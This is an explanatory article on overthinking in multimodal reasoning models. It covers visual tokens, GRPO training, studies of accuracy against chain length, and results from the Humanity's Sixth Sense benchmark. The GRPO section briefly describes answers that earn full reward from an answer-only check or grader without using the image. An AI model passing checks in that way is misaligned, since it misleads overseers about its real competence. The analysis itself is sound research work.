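# Overthinking in multimodal reasoning models on unfamiliar visual questions

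## How a reasoning model answers a question about an image

A multimodal reasoning model is an AI system that takes in images and text and is trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. On questions unlike those in its training data, the chain often gets longer without the answer improving, and sometimes a model that had the right answer early ends with a wrong one. Researchers call this overthinking, which roughly means continuing to reason after the model could first have answered correctly.

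People can often tell at a glance whether a vehicle will fit between two parked cars. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 models on 522 tasks, including a version of this question in which the picture has no scale markers. A model has to turn the picture into numbers, combine them with the words of the question, and then generate text one word at a time until it reaches an answer. It can make mistakes at each of these stages.

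### From picture to visual tokens

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To process an image, the model must turn it into a sequence of vectors too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these systems, describes the usual method. A vision encoder cuts the image into square patches of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels, flattens the pixels of each patch into a list, and converts that list into a vector. Further layers then update each patch's vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch of bumper also contains information about the car around it. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens.

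Details differ between systems. In the open model Qwen3-VL, a small network between the encoder and the language model merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single visual token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). GPT-6 Astra covers an image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, according to OpenAI's developer guide. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, which OpenAI bills as 1,229 tokens after applying a multiplier of 1.2. If the gap between the two parked cars is 160 pixels wide and 96 high in that picture, it takes up about fifteen of the 1,024 patches. The direct evidence about the gap is therefore a very small part of what the model receives, although the rest of the scene helps with scale and perspective.

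The visual tokens then join the words of the question in the model's context, the sequence it can use while generating text. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes, the patch vectors sit in the context just as the word vectors do, and the language model attends to both. Its successor, *Qwen3-VL*, keeps this basic arrangement but also feeds some extra visual detail into the first layers of its language model.

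### Writing the chain of thought

From here on the model predicts one token at a time. In symbols, it draws each new token *o*ₜ from a probability distribution

π(*o*ₜ | *q*, *I*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the question, *I* is the image and the remaining terms are all the tokens the model has written so far. The first word of the reasoning depends only on the picture and the question. The hundredth depends on the picture, the question and ninety-nine words of the model's own making.

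For the parked cars, a chain might first compare the gap with the length of the nearer sedan, then note that the vehicle looks longer than a sedan, and conclude that it will not fit. If the first step misjudges the gap, the mistake stays in the context, and the model can only correct it in a later step. Whether it does so depends on how strongly the image still influences it relative to the text. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of chain of thought in multimodal models, gives a simplified formal account of the text-only process. Each step depends on the input and the previous step, and the answer depends only on the last step. Under this account, a misreading in the first step carries through to the answer unless a later step corrects it.

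The model's attention mechanism reweights the items in the context for every new token, so the image has no guaranteed share of influence on what the model writes next. On the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting wrote an average of 2,896 reasoning tokens per task, followed by an answer of about 40 tokens. A reasoning chain of that length would contain more than twice as many tokens as the 1,024-pixel picture above.

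### What reasoning training rewards

Developers make a reasoning model by further training a backbone model that can already take in images and answer questions. The Qwen Team first fine-tuned its model to imitate long worked solutions, then finished with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own solutions, an automatic check scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring solutions more likely.

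The most common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, set out the version for image questions. For each question the model samples a group of answers, every one with its own chain of thought. Each answer gets a reward *R*, usually by comparison with a known correct answer, often with a little extra for correct formatting. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer did than its group:

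A = (R − mean R) / std R

*A* is the advantage, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes that answer's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Two further terms limit the size of each update and how far the model drifts from a reference version of itself.

Suppose the vehicle does fit, and the model samples four answers to the parking question:

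| Chain of thought | Final answer | Reward R | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the gap with the sedan beside it | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| Remarks that drivers usually leave enough room | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| Takes the gap to be shorter than it is | No | 0 | −1 |
| Reads the gap correctly, then doubts itself | No | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only the first answer had been right, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving that answer an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

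The chain in the second row never used the image, yet it gets the same reward as the chain that did, because an answer-only reward does not check whether the model used the image. In the fourth row, a correct reading of the gap gets the same penalty as a wrong one. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it cannot single out the sentence that contains the mistake.

Lucky answers like this do occur. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on their tasks with the images and videos removed. One task asked whether a seated musician could touch the conductor without standing up. The model replied that the conductor was too far away, which happened to match the reference answer, and the grader marked it correct. The model rarely repeated such passes, and it answered only 4 of the 522 tasks correctly on all three attempts. But the passes were concentrated among questions with two possible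 answers, such as the parking question. In training, a blind guess at that question would earn the full reward about half the time.

Developers know that a model can answer correctly without using the image, and they partly guard against this. When the Qwen Team assembled their worked solutions, they removed mathematics problems that one of their models could solve without seeing the image. This filter is sensible, but it doesn't check whether each chain of reasoning used the image. A chain that ignored the image can still reach the right answer to a problem that requires it, particularly when there are few answers to choose from.

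An answer's length also affects how strongly training adjusts each of its tokens. In the formula that Tian and colleagues give, the algorithm averages over the tokens of each answer, which in effect divides the advantage by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one is 200 tokens long and the other 2,000, each token carries a weight of −0.005 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, so a model that rambles before failing gets only a weak signal to write less. Short correct answers, however, are reinforced more per token than long ones, so the formula alone does not determine whether reasoning chains will grow.

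### Where the method came from

Reasoning models that take images are trained with methods first developed for text. Prompting language models to explain their steps before answering had already improved results in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 then showed how far training could take the idea. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed, in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers produced longer chains of reasoning, with passages of self-checking that nobody had written in, and scores rose in mathematics, code and logic. Text-only work of 2024 and 2025 then reported overthinking as a side effect, with redundant reasoning that used extra computation and could make answers worse. The survey reports that models going back over their work mostly confirm the answer they already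 had, which suggests why the extra text often helps so little. By March 2025, several groups had applied the same training to models that take images.

### Reasoning effort and chain length

Users of current models can adjust the reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's values range, depending on the model, from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar scale for the Claude models, where "max" puts no limit on the length of the reasoning and the model determines for each request whether to reason at all. GPT-6 Astra always reasons and rejects the value "none", according to the documentation for testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. People outside OpenAI can therefore use the setting to compare more reasoning with less on that model, but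 not to compare reasoning with no reasoning.

Chain length is the number of tokens the model actually wrote, which can differ greatly between models with the same effort label. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, two Google models both ran at "high", but Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 1,858 reasoning tokens per task and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 10,407. The average across all 25 models was around 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, for questions such as whether a car fits into a gap.

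### What makes a question unfamiliar

The parking question is a nuanced visual question, meaning that its answer must be inferred from cues in the image and everyday knowledge. Asking for a car's number plate would not qualify, because the answer is visible in the picture. Neither would asking whether a vehicle fits a gap when a diagram gives their lengths as 4.6 and 5.2 metres, because that takes only subtraction. Guo and colleagues used similar criteria to choose their tasks. They rejected questions that could be answered from a sharp close-up of the right spot or that required symbolic calculation or specialist knowledge, and they kept only questions on which independent reviewers agreed unanimously.

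An out-of-distribution question is of a kind poorly represented in a model's training data. Such questions overlap a good deal with nuanced ones in practice, because reasoning training leans towards schoolwork, but a question can be either without being both. A strange enough geometry problem, for example, would be out-of-distribution without being nuanced. More than 60 million school and undergraduate exercises make up most of the multimodal reasoning data in the *Qwen3-VL* report. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the strongest commercial models, so calling a question out-of-distribution for those models is usually an informed guess. Chain length may be a clue, since Hu and colleagues cite evidence from text models that it often reflects how close a problem is to the training data more than how much computation the problem needs.

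It helps to separate three kinds of unfamiliarity, since they do not all call for the same cure.

- **A new kind of question.** The street scene is ordinary, but the model has rarely had to judge whether something fits. The benchmark of Guo and colleagues is largely of this type: its pictures and clips come from the public web and may well have been in training data, while the questions are new.
- **An image that contradicts expectation.** Suppose the vehicle waiting to park is a child's pedal car. The words "vehicle" and "parked cars" suggest one answer, and the picture gives another. The Qwen Team found strong but mistaken assumptions of this sort in their own model and added training tasks to dislodge them, including counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading difficult clock faces.
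- **A skill absent from training.** The model may never have learned to judge depth in a flat picture, and so cannot tell a wide gap far away from a narrow one close by. OpenAI's guide warns that its vision models struggle with precise spatial localisation.

Some extra reasoning could plausibly help with a new kind of question, because the model has the skills and needs to find the right way to combine them. With a contradictory image, the model needs to look at the picture again, and writing more text based on the wrong assumption will probably entrench it. A missing skill is the hardest case, and reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching it. If every sampled answer is wrong, every advantage is zero, and the Qwen Team discarded questions on which all sixteen trial answers failed. Yes-or-no questions may be worse still, because the model will sometimes guess right and training will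 then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the guess.

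## How accuracy changes as the chain of thought grows

Researchers have measured the effect of longer reasoning in several ways. Some compare the long chains that a model happens to write with the short ones. Others run the same questions at several effort settings. A third group interrupts a chain partway and makes the model answer from the reasoning so far, and the most detailed studies do this after every step. Published results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method.

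### Comparing long chains with short ones

Comparisons between models give conflicting results. *MMR-Life* (2026), a benchmark of real-life questions that each involve several images, plots 14 models and finds that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of output length. In *ThinkWise* (2026), two models known for long chains of thought, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, wrote responses three to eight times as long as those of the paper's own model and had lower average accuracy. Both findings can be true because the models also differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could account for the scores.

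Comparing chains from a single model removes those differences, but the short and long chains still come from different questions. *Vision-aligned Latent Reasoning for Multi-modal Large Language Model* (2026) groups the answers of one model, Ocean-R1, by the length of its reasoning. On MMVP, a test of basic visual details, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 56.5% for chains of about 300 tokens. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that a model loses touch with the image as it writes. Question difficulty could also explain the drop, because a model writes more on hard questions and gets more of them wrong.

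Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, whatever the length of its chain. It usually writes short chains for easy questions and long chains for hard ones:

| | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 right out of 80 | 18 right out of 20 |
| Hard questions | 8 right out of 20 | 32 right out of 80 |
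| All questions | 80% right | 50% right |

In this example, long chains look 30 points less accurate than short ones, although length has no effect. The comparison can even hide a benefit. If long chains raised accuracy by five points on both kinds of question, 55% of them would reach the correct answer, but they would still look 25 points worse than the short ones.

There is good experimental evidence that difficulty lengthens chains. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, borrowed a classic psychology test in which people look for a target among distracting items. People spot a red T among black Ts at once, however many letters there are, but they take longer to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts with every letter added. Wick gave such pictures to several models and counted reasoning tokens instead of measuring reaction time. When the target stood out, no model's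 token use grew by more than half a token per extra letter. In the harder search, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for each extra letter when the target was present, and it was still right 98% of the time with 32 letters.

Wick also checked whether small letters were simply hard to read. GPT-5.5 used no more tokens on slightly blurred pictures than on the sharp originals. When Wick removed color altogether and asked for a black T among black Ls, the model's token use on pictures without a T rose from about 80 with four letters to 422 with 32. When asked to count the Ts, it sometimes wrote more than a thousand tokens and was right 99.3% of the time. Wick acknowledges that models may just describe busier pictures at greater length. Letters on a white background are also very different from street scenes. Still, the extra tokens seem to help. On a task that required confirming there was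 no tilted bar among vertical ones, GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 241 tokens and got all 100 trials right. Claude Opus 4.8, which barely reasoned on this task, got 51 right.

A long chain may mean that the question is hard and the model is handling it well, so raw correlations between chain length and error are very hard to interpret. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) finds no clear correlation on benchmarks that mostly test perception. On benchmarks that mostly test reasoning, wrong answers do have longer chains, which the paper attributes to harder problems needing more exploration.

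Two papers try to control for difficulty. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) looks at questions that a model answered correctly with reasoning off but incorrectly with it on. The chains on these questions were 1.12 to 1.41 times the average length, depending on model size. This is better evidence, because the model could apparently answer the questions. But some of the correct answers will have been guesses, and a model that is unsure will both guess more and write more.

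*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares several chains written for the same question. Length hardly mattered for easy questions, which the model got right anyway, or for the hardest, which it nearly always got wrong. On questions that the model solved some of the time, accuracy peaked when the chain was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. Part of that peak results from how the paper measures length, which is in standard deviations from the mean of the *correct* chains for that question. If only two chains were correct, neither can lie more than one standard deviation from their own mean, so any chain further out must be wrong. Comparing finished chains also can't show whether the length caused the error or the error caused the length, since a chain that goes wrong early may run long because the model adds steps to correct the error.

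### Changing the effort setting

Testers can get around the problem of difficulty by running the same questions at different effort settings. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) does this with VisReason, a set of 1,505 everyday visual puzzles in ten categories, using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Category | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
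| Counting patterns | 15.2 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| Combining visual and written clues | 45.1 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Board games | 30.4 | 36.3 | 42.2 |
| Inducing a rule | 37.5 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D | 30.8 | 28.5 | 26.9 |
| Sudoku | 15.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Average of all ten categories | 28.1 | 31.8 | 33.2 |

Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points with the first increase in reasoning effort, but by only 1.4 with the second. People scored 71.4% on the same puzzles, so at this rate extra effort would not close much of the gap. The gains were also uneven across categories. The average weights each category equally, and counting alone accounts for 2.2 of the 5.1 points gained between low and high effort. The counting scores are consistent with a category of about 46 questions, so about ten questions account for over two fifths of the improvement.

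The declines call for the same caution. The 3D scores are consistent with a test of about 130 questions, so the drop there is only five questions and could easily be chance. The Sudoku decline is more striking because the score nearly halved on a task that seems to require patient deduction. The model probably knows the rules, since it solved all ten puzzles in an easy Sudoku set. It may be misreading digits in the picture, which would spoil every deduction based on them, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

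*MMR-Life* also varied the reasoning budget of individual models and found a similar split. Longer chains improved accuracy on questions that depended on analogy, but not on questions that required inducing a rule. Across the models in the paper, longer reasoning goes with higher scores, but giving a single model more reasoning helps only on some kinds of question.

Asking a model to explain its steps is a weaker version of the same experiment. This prompting raised the VisReason score of GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, by 1.1 points on average, but it helped little or did harm on counting, where extra effort helped GPT-5-mini most. Results from prompting are therefore weak evidence about models trained to reason.

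Testers control the effort setting, so a difference in accuracy larger than chance would explain is an effect of the setting. But the setting changes more than the length of the chain of thought. At high effort, the model may approach the problem differently from the first sentence onward. A wrong final answer also doesn't show whether the model had the right answer earlier, so testers have to look within a single chain to find out.

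### Interrupting a chain

Tian and colleagues cut the chains of thought of three open reasoning models (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1) at commas, full stops and line breaks. At each cut, they prompted the model to answer immediately. This let them plot accuracy against the share of the chain completed, from 0%, where the model answers directly, to 100%, where it finishes its reasoning.

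Accuracy rose substantially in the early part of the chain, levelled off and then fell. The fall was clearest on MMStar, whose questions depend heavily on the image, and HallusionBench, which uses deceptive or easily misread pictures. On both, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled almost all the benefit of reasoning. Tian and colleagues trace the decline to the model relying less on the image as it writes. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise and fall, because the same questions were scored at every point in the chain.

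However, the curves show only the net change in accuracy. If 60 questions out of 100 are right at the peak and 58 at the end, the model may have lost two correct answers and gained none, in which case reasoning past the peak changed very little. It may also have lost twelve and gained ten, in which case a good stopping rule could raise accuracy considerably. The percentages of chain length also can't be used directly to decide when to stop, because nobody knows where 60% of a chain lies until the model has finished it.

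### Forcing an answer after every step

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) count the lost answers by checking what a model would answer after each step of its finished chain. They treat each line as a step. They keep the first *i* steps, called a prefix, and append a sentence in which the model says it has suddenly got the answer, followed by the opening of an answer box. The model fills in the box. A second, smaller model extracts the answer, and the researchers compare it with the correct one. They do this for every prefix, including the empty one.

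Call the correct answer *y*, the number of steps *N*, and the forced answer after *i* steps *a*ᵢ. The first correct prefix is then

τ = the smallest *i* for which *a*ᵢ = *y*,

with τ = ∞ if no prefix gives the correct answer. Everything after step τ is overthinking. If the final answer *a*_N is still correct, the overthinking is verbose: it used extra computation and did no damage. If *a*_N is wrong, it is harmful. For each question *x*, let *h*(*x*) be 1 if τ is finite and *a*_N is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The harmful overthinking rate of a set of questions *D* is the average

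H = (1/|D|) Σ *h*(*x*).

Consider a street scene and the question of how many cars are parked there. The correct answer is seven, and the model writes six steps:

| Steps kept | What the latest step adds | Forced answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 6 | No |
| 1 | Counts four cars on the near side | 4 | No |
| 2 | Counts three on the far side | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | Adds the two and gets seven | 7 | Yes |
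| 4 | Questions whether the van is a car | 6 | No |
| 5 | Concludes that it is | 7 | Yes |
| 6 | Takes one of the far cars to be driving past | 6 | No |

Here τ = 2 and *N* = 6, so the model wrote four more steps than it needed. It ended on a wrong answer after having a correct one, so *h* = 1. If it had stopped after step 5, the chain would have counted as verbose overthinking with three wasted steps. Briefly losing the correct answer at step 4 does not affect the classification, because the model recovered it.

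Suppose the model answers ten questions. It ends correctly on six, never reaches the correct answer on two, and behaves as in the table on the other two. H is then 2/10, or 20%, and ordinary accuracy is 60%. Perfect stopping, which ends each chain at its first correct prefix, would raise accuracy to 80%. This gain always equals H, because both measure the share of questions on which the model reached the correct answer but ended with a wrong one. The paper's large gain from perfect stopping and its high harmful rate are therefore the same result.

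### What the step-by-step method found

Caldarella and colleagues applied the method to five open models trained for visual reasoning: DualMind-VLM, MM-Eureka, ThinkLite-VL, VL-Rethinker and R1-VL. The six benchmarks range from diagrams in school science (AI2D) to competition mathematics with figures (MathVision). Averaging the five models' results on each gives this picture, with accuracy and H in percent:

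| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with full chain | Accuracy stopping at first correct prefix | Steps written | Steps to first correct prefix | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 81.9 | 82.6 | 88.6 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| VMCBench | 75.7 | 76.5 | 84.5 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| MMStar | 60.8 | 63.1 | 73.5 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| MathVista | 65.3 | 70.6 | 81.3 | 23.1 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
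| MathVerse | 37.1 | 50.3 | 63.0 | 26.1 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| MathVision | 24.9 | 29.6 | 51.4 | 32.3 | 18.2 | 21.8 |

The models wrote far more steps than they needed. On AI2D they averaged nearly ten steps when one or two would have been enough, and they could often answer before writing any. The true surplus is probably larger than the table shows, because the calculation treats every step as needed when a chain never reaches the answer. The surplus also depends a lot on how a model was trained. DualMind-VLM, trained to choose between a quick answer and a reasoned one, wrote about five surplus steps per chain, compared with 15 to 18 for R1-VL.

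Models were still more accurate with the full chain of thought than with none in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was ThinkLite-VL on VMCBench, which lost 0.6 points. The gain was 13 points on the mathematics benchmark MathVerse but small outside mathematics, at about two points on MMStar and under one on AI2D and VMCBench.

The models lost the most accuracy on MathVision, where ThinkLite-VL had the largest single loss. It reached the right answer at some point on 54.6% of the questions but had lost it by the end on almost half of those, which left its final accuracy at 28.3%. Perfect stopping would therefore have gained it 26.3 points. The paper's table supports this figure, but the paper gives smaller maximums elsewhere. The abstract gives 21%, which matches the MathVision gap in a chart averaged over models, and the main text gives 23.3, which is the result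 for R1-VL.

Most individual steps don't change whether the answer is correct, and slightly more steps correct an answer than spoil one, which fits the finding that full chains beat no chains. The next step led to a wrong answer from 3.5% of prefixes with a correct one (14,394 times), and to the correct answer from 3.8% of prefixes with a wrong one (16,965 times). The damage occurs because the models can't reliably predict whether the next step will correct or spoil an answer. Caldarella and colleagues also found that ending a chain once the answer has stopped changing saves steps but doesn't lower H, and that most losses come from misreading the image and slips of logic, with far fewer from arithmetic.

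In their tests, the probability of staying correct after the first correct prefix drops quickly and settles at around 0.2 after about a hundred further steps. This result is less serious than it sounds. Chains averaged between 4 and 46 steps, so very few can have run for another hundred, and those that did were probably on questions the model found especially hard. The low figure therefore probably reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the length of the chains, a problem with any comparison of long chains with short ones.

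The losses also occur without images. Caldarella and colleagues tested two models on text-only questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. Qwen3 scored 55.8% on GPQA and would have scored 77.9% with perfect stopping. On AIME, perfect stopping would have raised its score from 58.3% to 91.7% and cut the average length from 373 steps to 30. InternS1 would have gained 20 points on GPQA and 33 on AIME. The effect of a long chain on how a model uses the image therefore cannot be the only cause of harmful overthinking.

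### How much of the harmful rate is luck

Perfect stopping requires knowing the correct answer in advance, as Caldarella and colleagues state, so no real system could achieve these gains this way. A more serious problem is that the method gives the model many attempts at each question and credits it if any attempt is right.

Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, then guesses again independently. Its final answer is right 25% of the time, but at least one of its two guesses is right 1 − (3/4)² = 43.75% of the time. The method would count the difference, nearly 19%, as the harmful rate, even though every correct answer the model dropped was a lucky guess. A third guess would raise the rate to 33%. The step counts show that real models change their answers less freely than this, but on questions where their confidence is low, some of the "lost" answers must also be lucky guesses.

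Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck explained the result, models should lose correct answers more often in multiple choice, where a guess is more likely to be right. But among questions that a model solved at some point, it lost the answer on 11% of the multiple-choice ones and 24% of the free-form ones, where it has to produce the answer itself.

This reply is unconvincing because the multiple-choice and free-form questions also differ in subject and difficulty. AI2D, MMStar and VMCBench are multiple-choice benchmarks, so the free-form questions come from the three mathematics sets, which have the longest chains and the highest harmful rates. The text-only tests show the same pattern, with 27% lost in multiple choice and 40% in free form, but their multiple-choice questions come from GPQA and their free-form questions from AIME.

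Difficulty alone could produce the difference. If a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses twice on each of the other 20, luck creates about 4 harmful cases among 89 solved questions, a rate of 4%. If it knows the answers to only 30 of 100 harder free-form questions, it guesses twice on each of the other 70. Each guess might have a 20% chance of being right, as could happen when the answer is a small whole number. Luck then creates about 11 harmful cases among 55 solved questions, a rate of 20%. The harmful rate is five times as high in free form because the model guesses more often, even though each guess is less likely to be right.

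Caldarella and colleagues also reran VL-Rethinker on MathVision with different random seeds, different wording for the forced answer and a different model to extract it. The position of the first correct prefix stayed very similar from run to run, which luck alone would not produce. But VL-Rethinker answered 28% of these questions correctly before writing a step, and on 41% it never reached the answer. If those questions behave the same way in every run, the rankings of questions will agree closely across runs, even if the position varies on the remaining 31%, where the answer appears partway.

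The AIME results are the best evidence that models don't reach correct answers during reasoning only by luck, although the paper doesn't use them this way. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Thirty random guesses would include the correct answer about 3% of the time, yet Qwen3 reached and then lost it on a third of the problems. Qwen3 may have remembered some answers from its training data, since it got 25% right without any reasoning, but it would still have had those answers and given them up. The exact rate is unreliable with so few problems, but the conclusion that models lose answers they had good reason to give seems fairly secure.

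It is less clear how often models reach a correct answer and then abandon it on visual questions. A fair test would put the same questions in both formats, or count only correct answers that the model keeps for several steps. It could also pick a wrong option for each multiple-choice question beforehand and count how often the model reaches and then leaves it, which would show how many such changes to expect from indecision alone. Until someone runs such a test, MMStar gives a rough range, since two studies used it, though with different models. Caldarella and colleagues find that stopping each chain at its first correct answer would add about ten points to accuracy. Tian and colleagues' curves show a gain of a little over two points from stopping every chain at the same relative point, without knowing the answers.

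## Results on questions people answer at a glance

The step-by-step studies tested open models, mostly on mathematics and science questions. The most detailed evidence on stronger models and everyday scenes comes from Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS), a benchmark that Guo and colleagues published in October 2026. HSS includes the parking question.

### How the benchmark works

Human annotators wrote 3,466 questions about photographs, paintings and video clips. Three rounds of reviewers then applied the criteria described earlier, and the first round alone removed two thirds of the questions. The 522 survivors cover 288 images and 234 videos, in four domains:

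| Domain | Example | Tasks | People (% correct) | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | From which side did a traveler in a painting enter the scene? | 134 | 97.0 | 58.2 |
| Physical space | Which way is the wind blowing, judging by a flag? | 176 | 94.9 | 53.6 |
| Social understanding | Who at a meeting is paying the least attention? | 110 | 89.1 | 46.1 |
| Context and patterns | Whose gaze breaks the pattern set by the rest of a group? | 102 | 89.2 | 55.6 |

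"At a glance" is a loose description of the video tasks, since the median clip lasts 76 seconds and the longest 28 minutes.

Models answer in their own words. Each task has a reference answer and a rubric listing the points an answer must contain, and an answer passes only if it contains all of them. In one video, a woman in a dark apron takes objects from other workers, and the question asks why. The reference answer is that she is inspecting their work, taking each piece, examining it and giving it back. GPT-6 Astra passed when it answered directly, because it described both the examination and the return. In another run, with tools for cropping and enlarging frames, it called her an inspector checking that the pieces were made correctly. It failed because this answer met only half of the rubric.

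That seems harsh, because the second answer does explain why she takes the objects. But 71.5% of the 522 tasks have only one criterion, so partly correct answers can lose credit this way only on the other 149 or so. Each model tries every task three times, and its overall accuracy is the share of attempts that pass, averaged across tasks.

Claude Opus 5 grades the answers by comparing them with the reference, without seeing the picture. Guo and colleagues had judges from OpenAI and Google regrade five models' answers. Any two judges agreed on more than 95% of answers, all three ranked the models in the same order, and Claude Opus 5 showed no sign of favoring its own answers. However, all three judges were told to treat the reference as correct, so their agreement does not show whether the reference is correct.

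Some of the reference answers are debatable. In the traveler question, the correct answer is the bottom edge of the painting. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "the lower-left side" on all three attempts, which is nearly right. Another task asks what caused a pile of debris, and the reference answer is that the image doesn't reveal it, which is an odd fit for a benchmark about inferring what a picture implies. Still, faulty references can't explain most of the gap between models and people. People answering a question for the first time would usually fail to match a faulty reference too, and they matched the references 93.1% of the time.

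The human score comes from twenty annotators. It is high partly because the reviewers kept only questions on which they all agreed. The gap of about 40 points between people and the best model in the paper therefore applies to questions whose answers people find clear, and it would probably be smaller on an unfiltered set. Even on the 63 tasks where people said they were unsure, they got 85.7% right.

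The benchmark's makers have a stake in its results. Scale AI built it with Elorian, which develops its own specialized visual models. In *Reasoning Doesn’t Start With Language*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Elorian's chief executive, Andrew Dai, about why scaling up language-centered models may not solve visual reasoning. Poor results from those models on the benchmark support Elorian's case. But the makers have released the questions, so outsiders can check them.

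### Accuracy without the image

When Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. It passed 67 tasks at least once, though rarely on every attempt. It did better on the video questions (11.7%) than on the image questions (2.4%), so the wording of the video questions may contain more clues to the answers.

The control probably understates how well a model can do by guessing. In the control, the model was instructed to admit when it lacked the information to answer, and not to guess. A model that has the picture but can't work out the answer has no such instruction and can guess. The control does show that the text of the questions rarely gives the answer away, but some of the 53.6% will be lucky guesses, and we can't tell from the control how many.

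### Longer reasoning and accuracy across models

GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the 25 models, and 20 of them scored below 40%. These nine show how little accuracy has to do with the length of the reasoning:

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy (%) | Average reasoning tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 53.6 | 2,896 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 46.6 | 2,298 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, xhigh | 44.6 | 1,496 |
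| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 41.6 | 10,407 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high | 39.8 | 1,858 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, max | 33.0 | 7,423 |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | 31.2 | 3,298 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 30.0 | 3,630 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 22.7 | 5,794 |

Across all 25 models, the correlation between average reasoning tokens and accuracy is about −0.05, which is practically zero. The most useful comparisons are between models from the same company, since companies may divide text into tokens differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 5.6 times as many reasoning tokens as Gemini 3.7 Flash and was 1.8 points more accurate. Each score has a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the two models may be equally accurate. On questions about physical space, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model with shorter reasoning, scored higher (40.9% to 37.5%).

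From OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy rose by 16.6 points while the average reasoning chain became 37% shorter. The improvement therefore didn't come from more reasoning, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol would have done better by writing less.

Guo and colleagues write that models "frequently overthink without arriving at the correct answer". Caldarella and colleagues define overthinking more strictly, requiring the reasoning chain to have reached the correct answer at some point. The token counts show only that long reasoning often ends in a wrong answer.

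### More effort from the same model

Guo and colleagues also ran three models at several effort settings, with one attempt per task. They give the results for eleven subdomains, such as "theory of mind" or "hidden and invisible". Weighting each subdomain by its number of tasks gives these overall accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 47.6 | 49.9 |
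| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.7 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 44.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8 | 40.1 | 40.4 | – | – |

At low effort, the three models were about equally accurate. GPT-6 Astra's lead came almost entirely from its gains at higher effort settings. It improved by 11 points, closing about a fifth of the gap between its low-effort score and the human score. Claude Opus 5.5 gained about six points, mostly between low and medium, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained less than three. An unweighted average over the subdomains gave nearly the same results, with GPT-6 Astra rising from 40 at medium to 49 at max.

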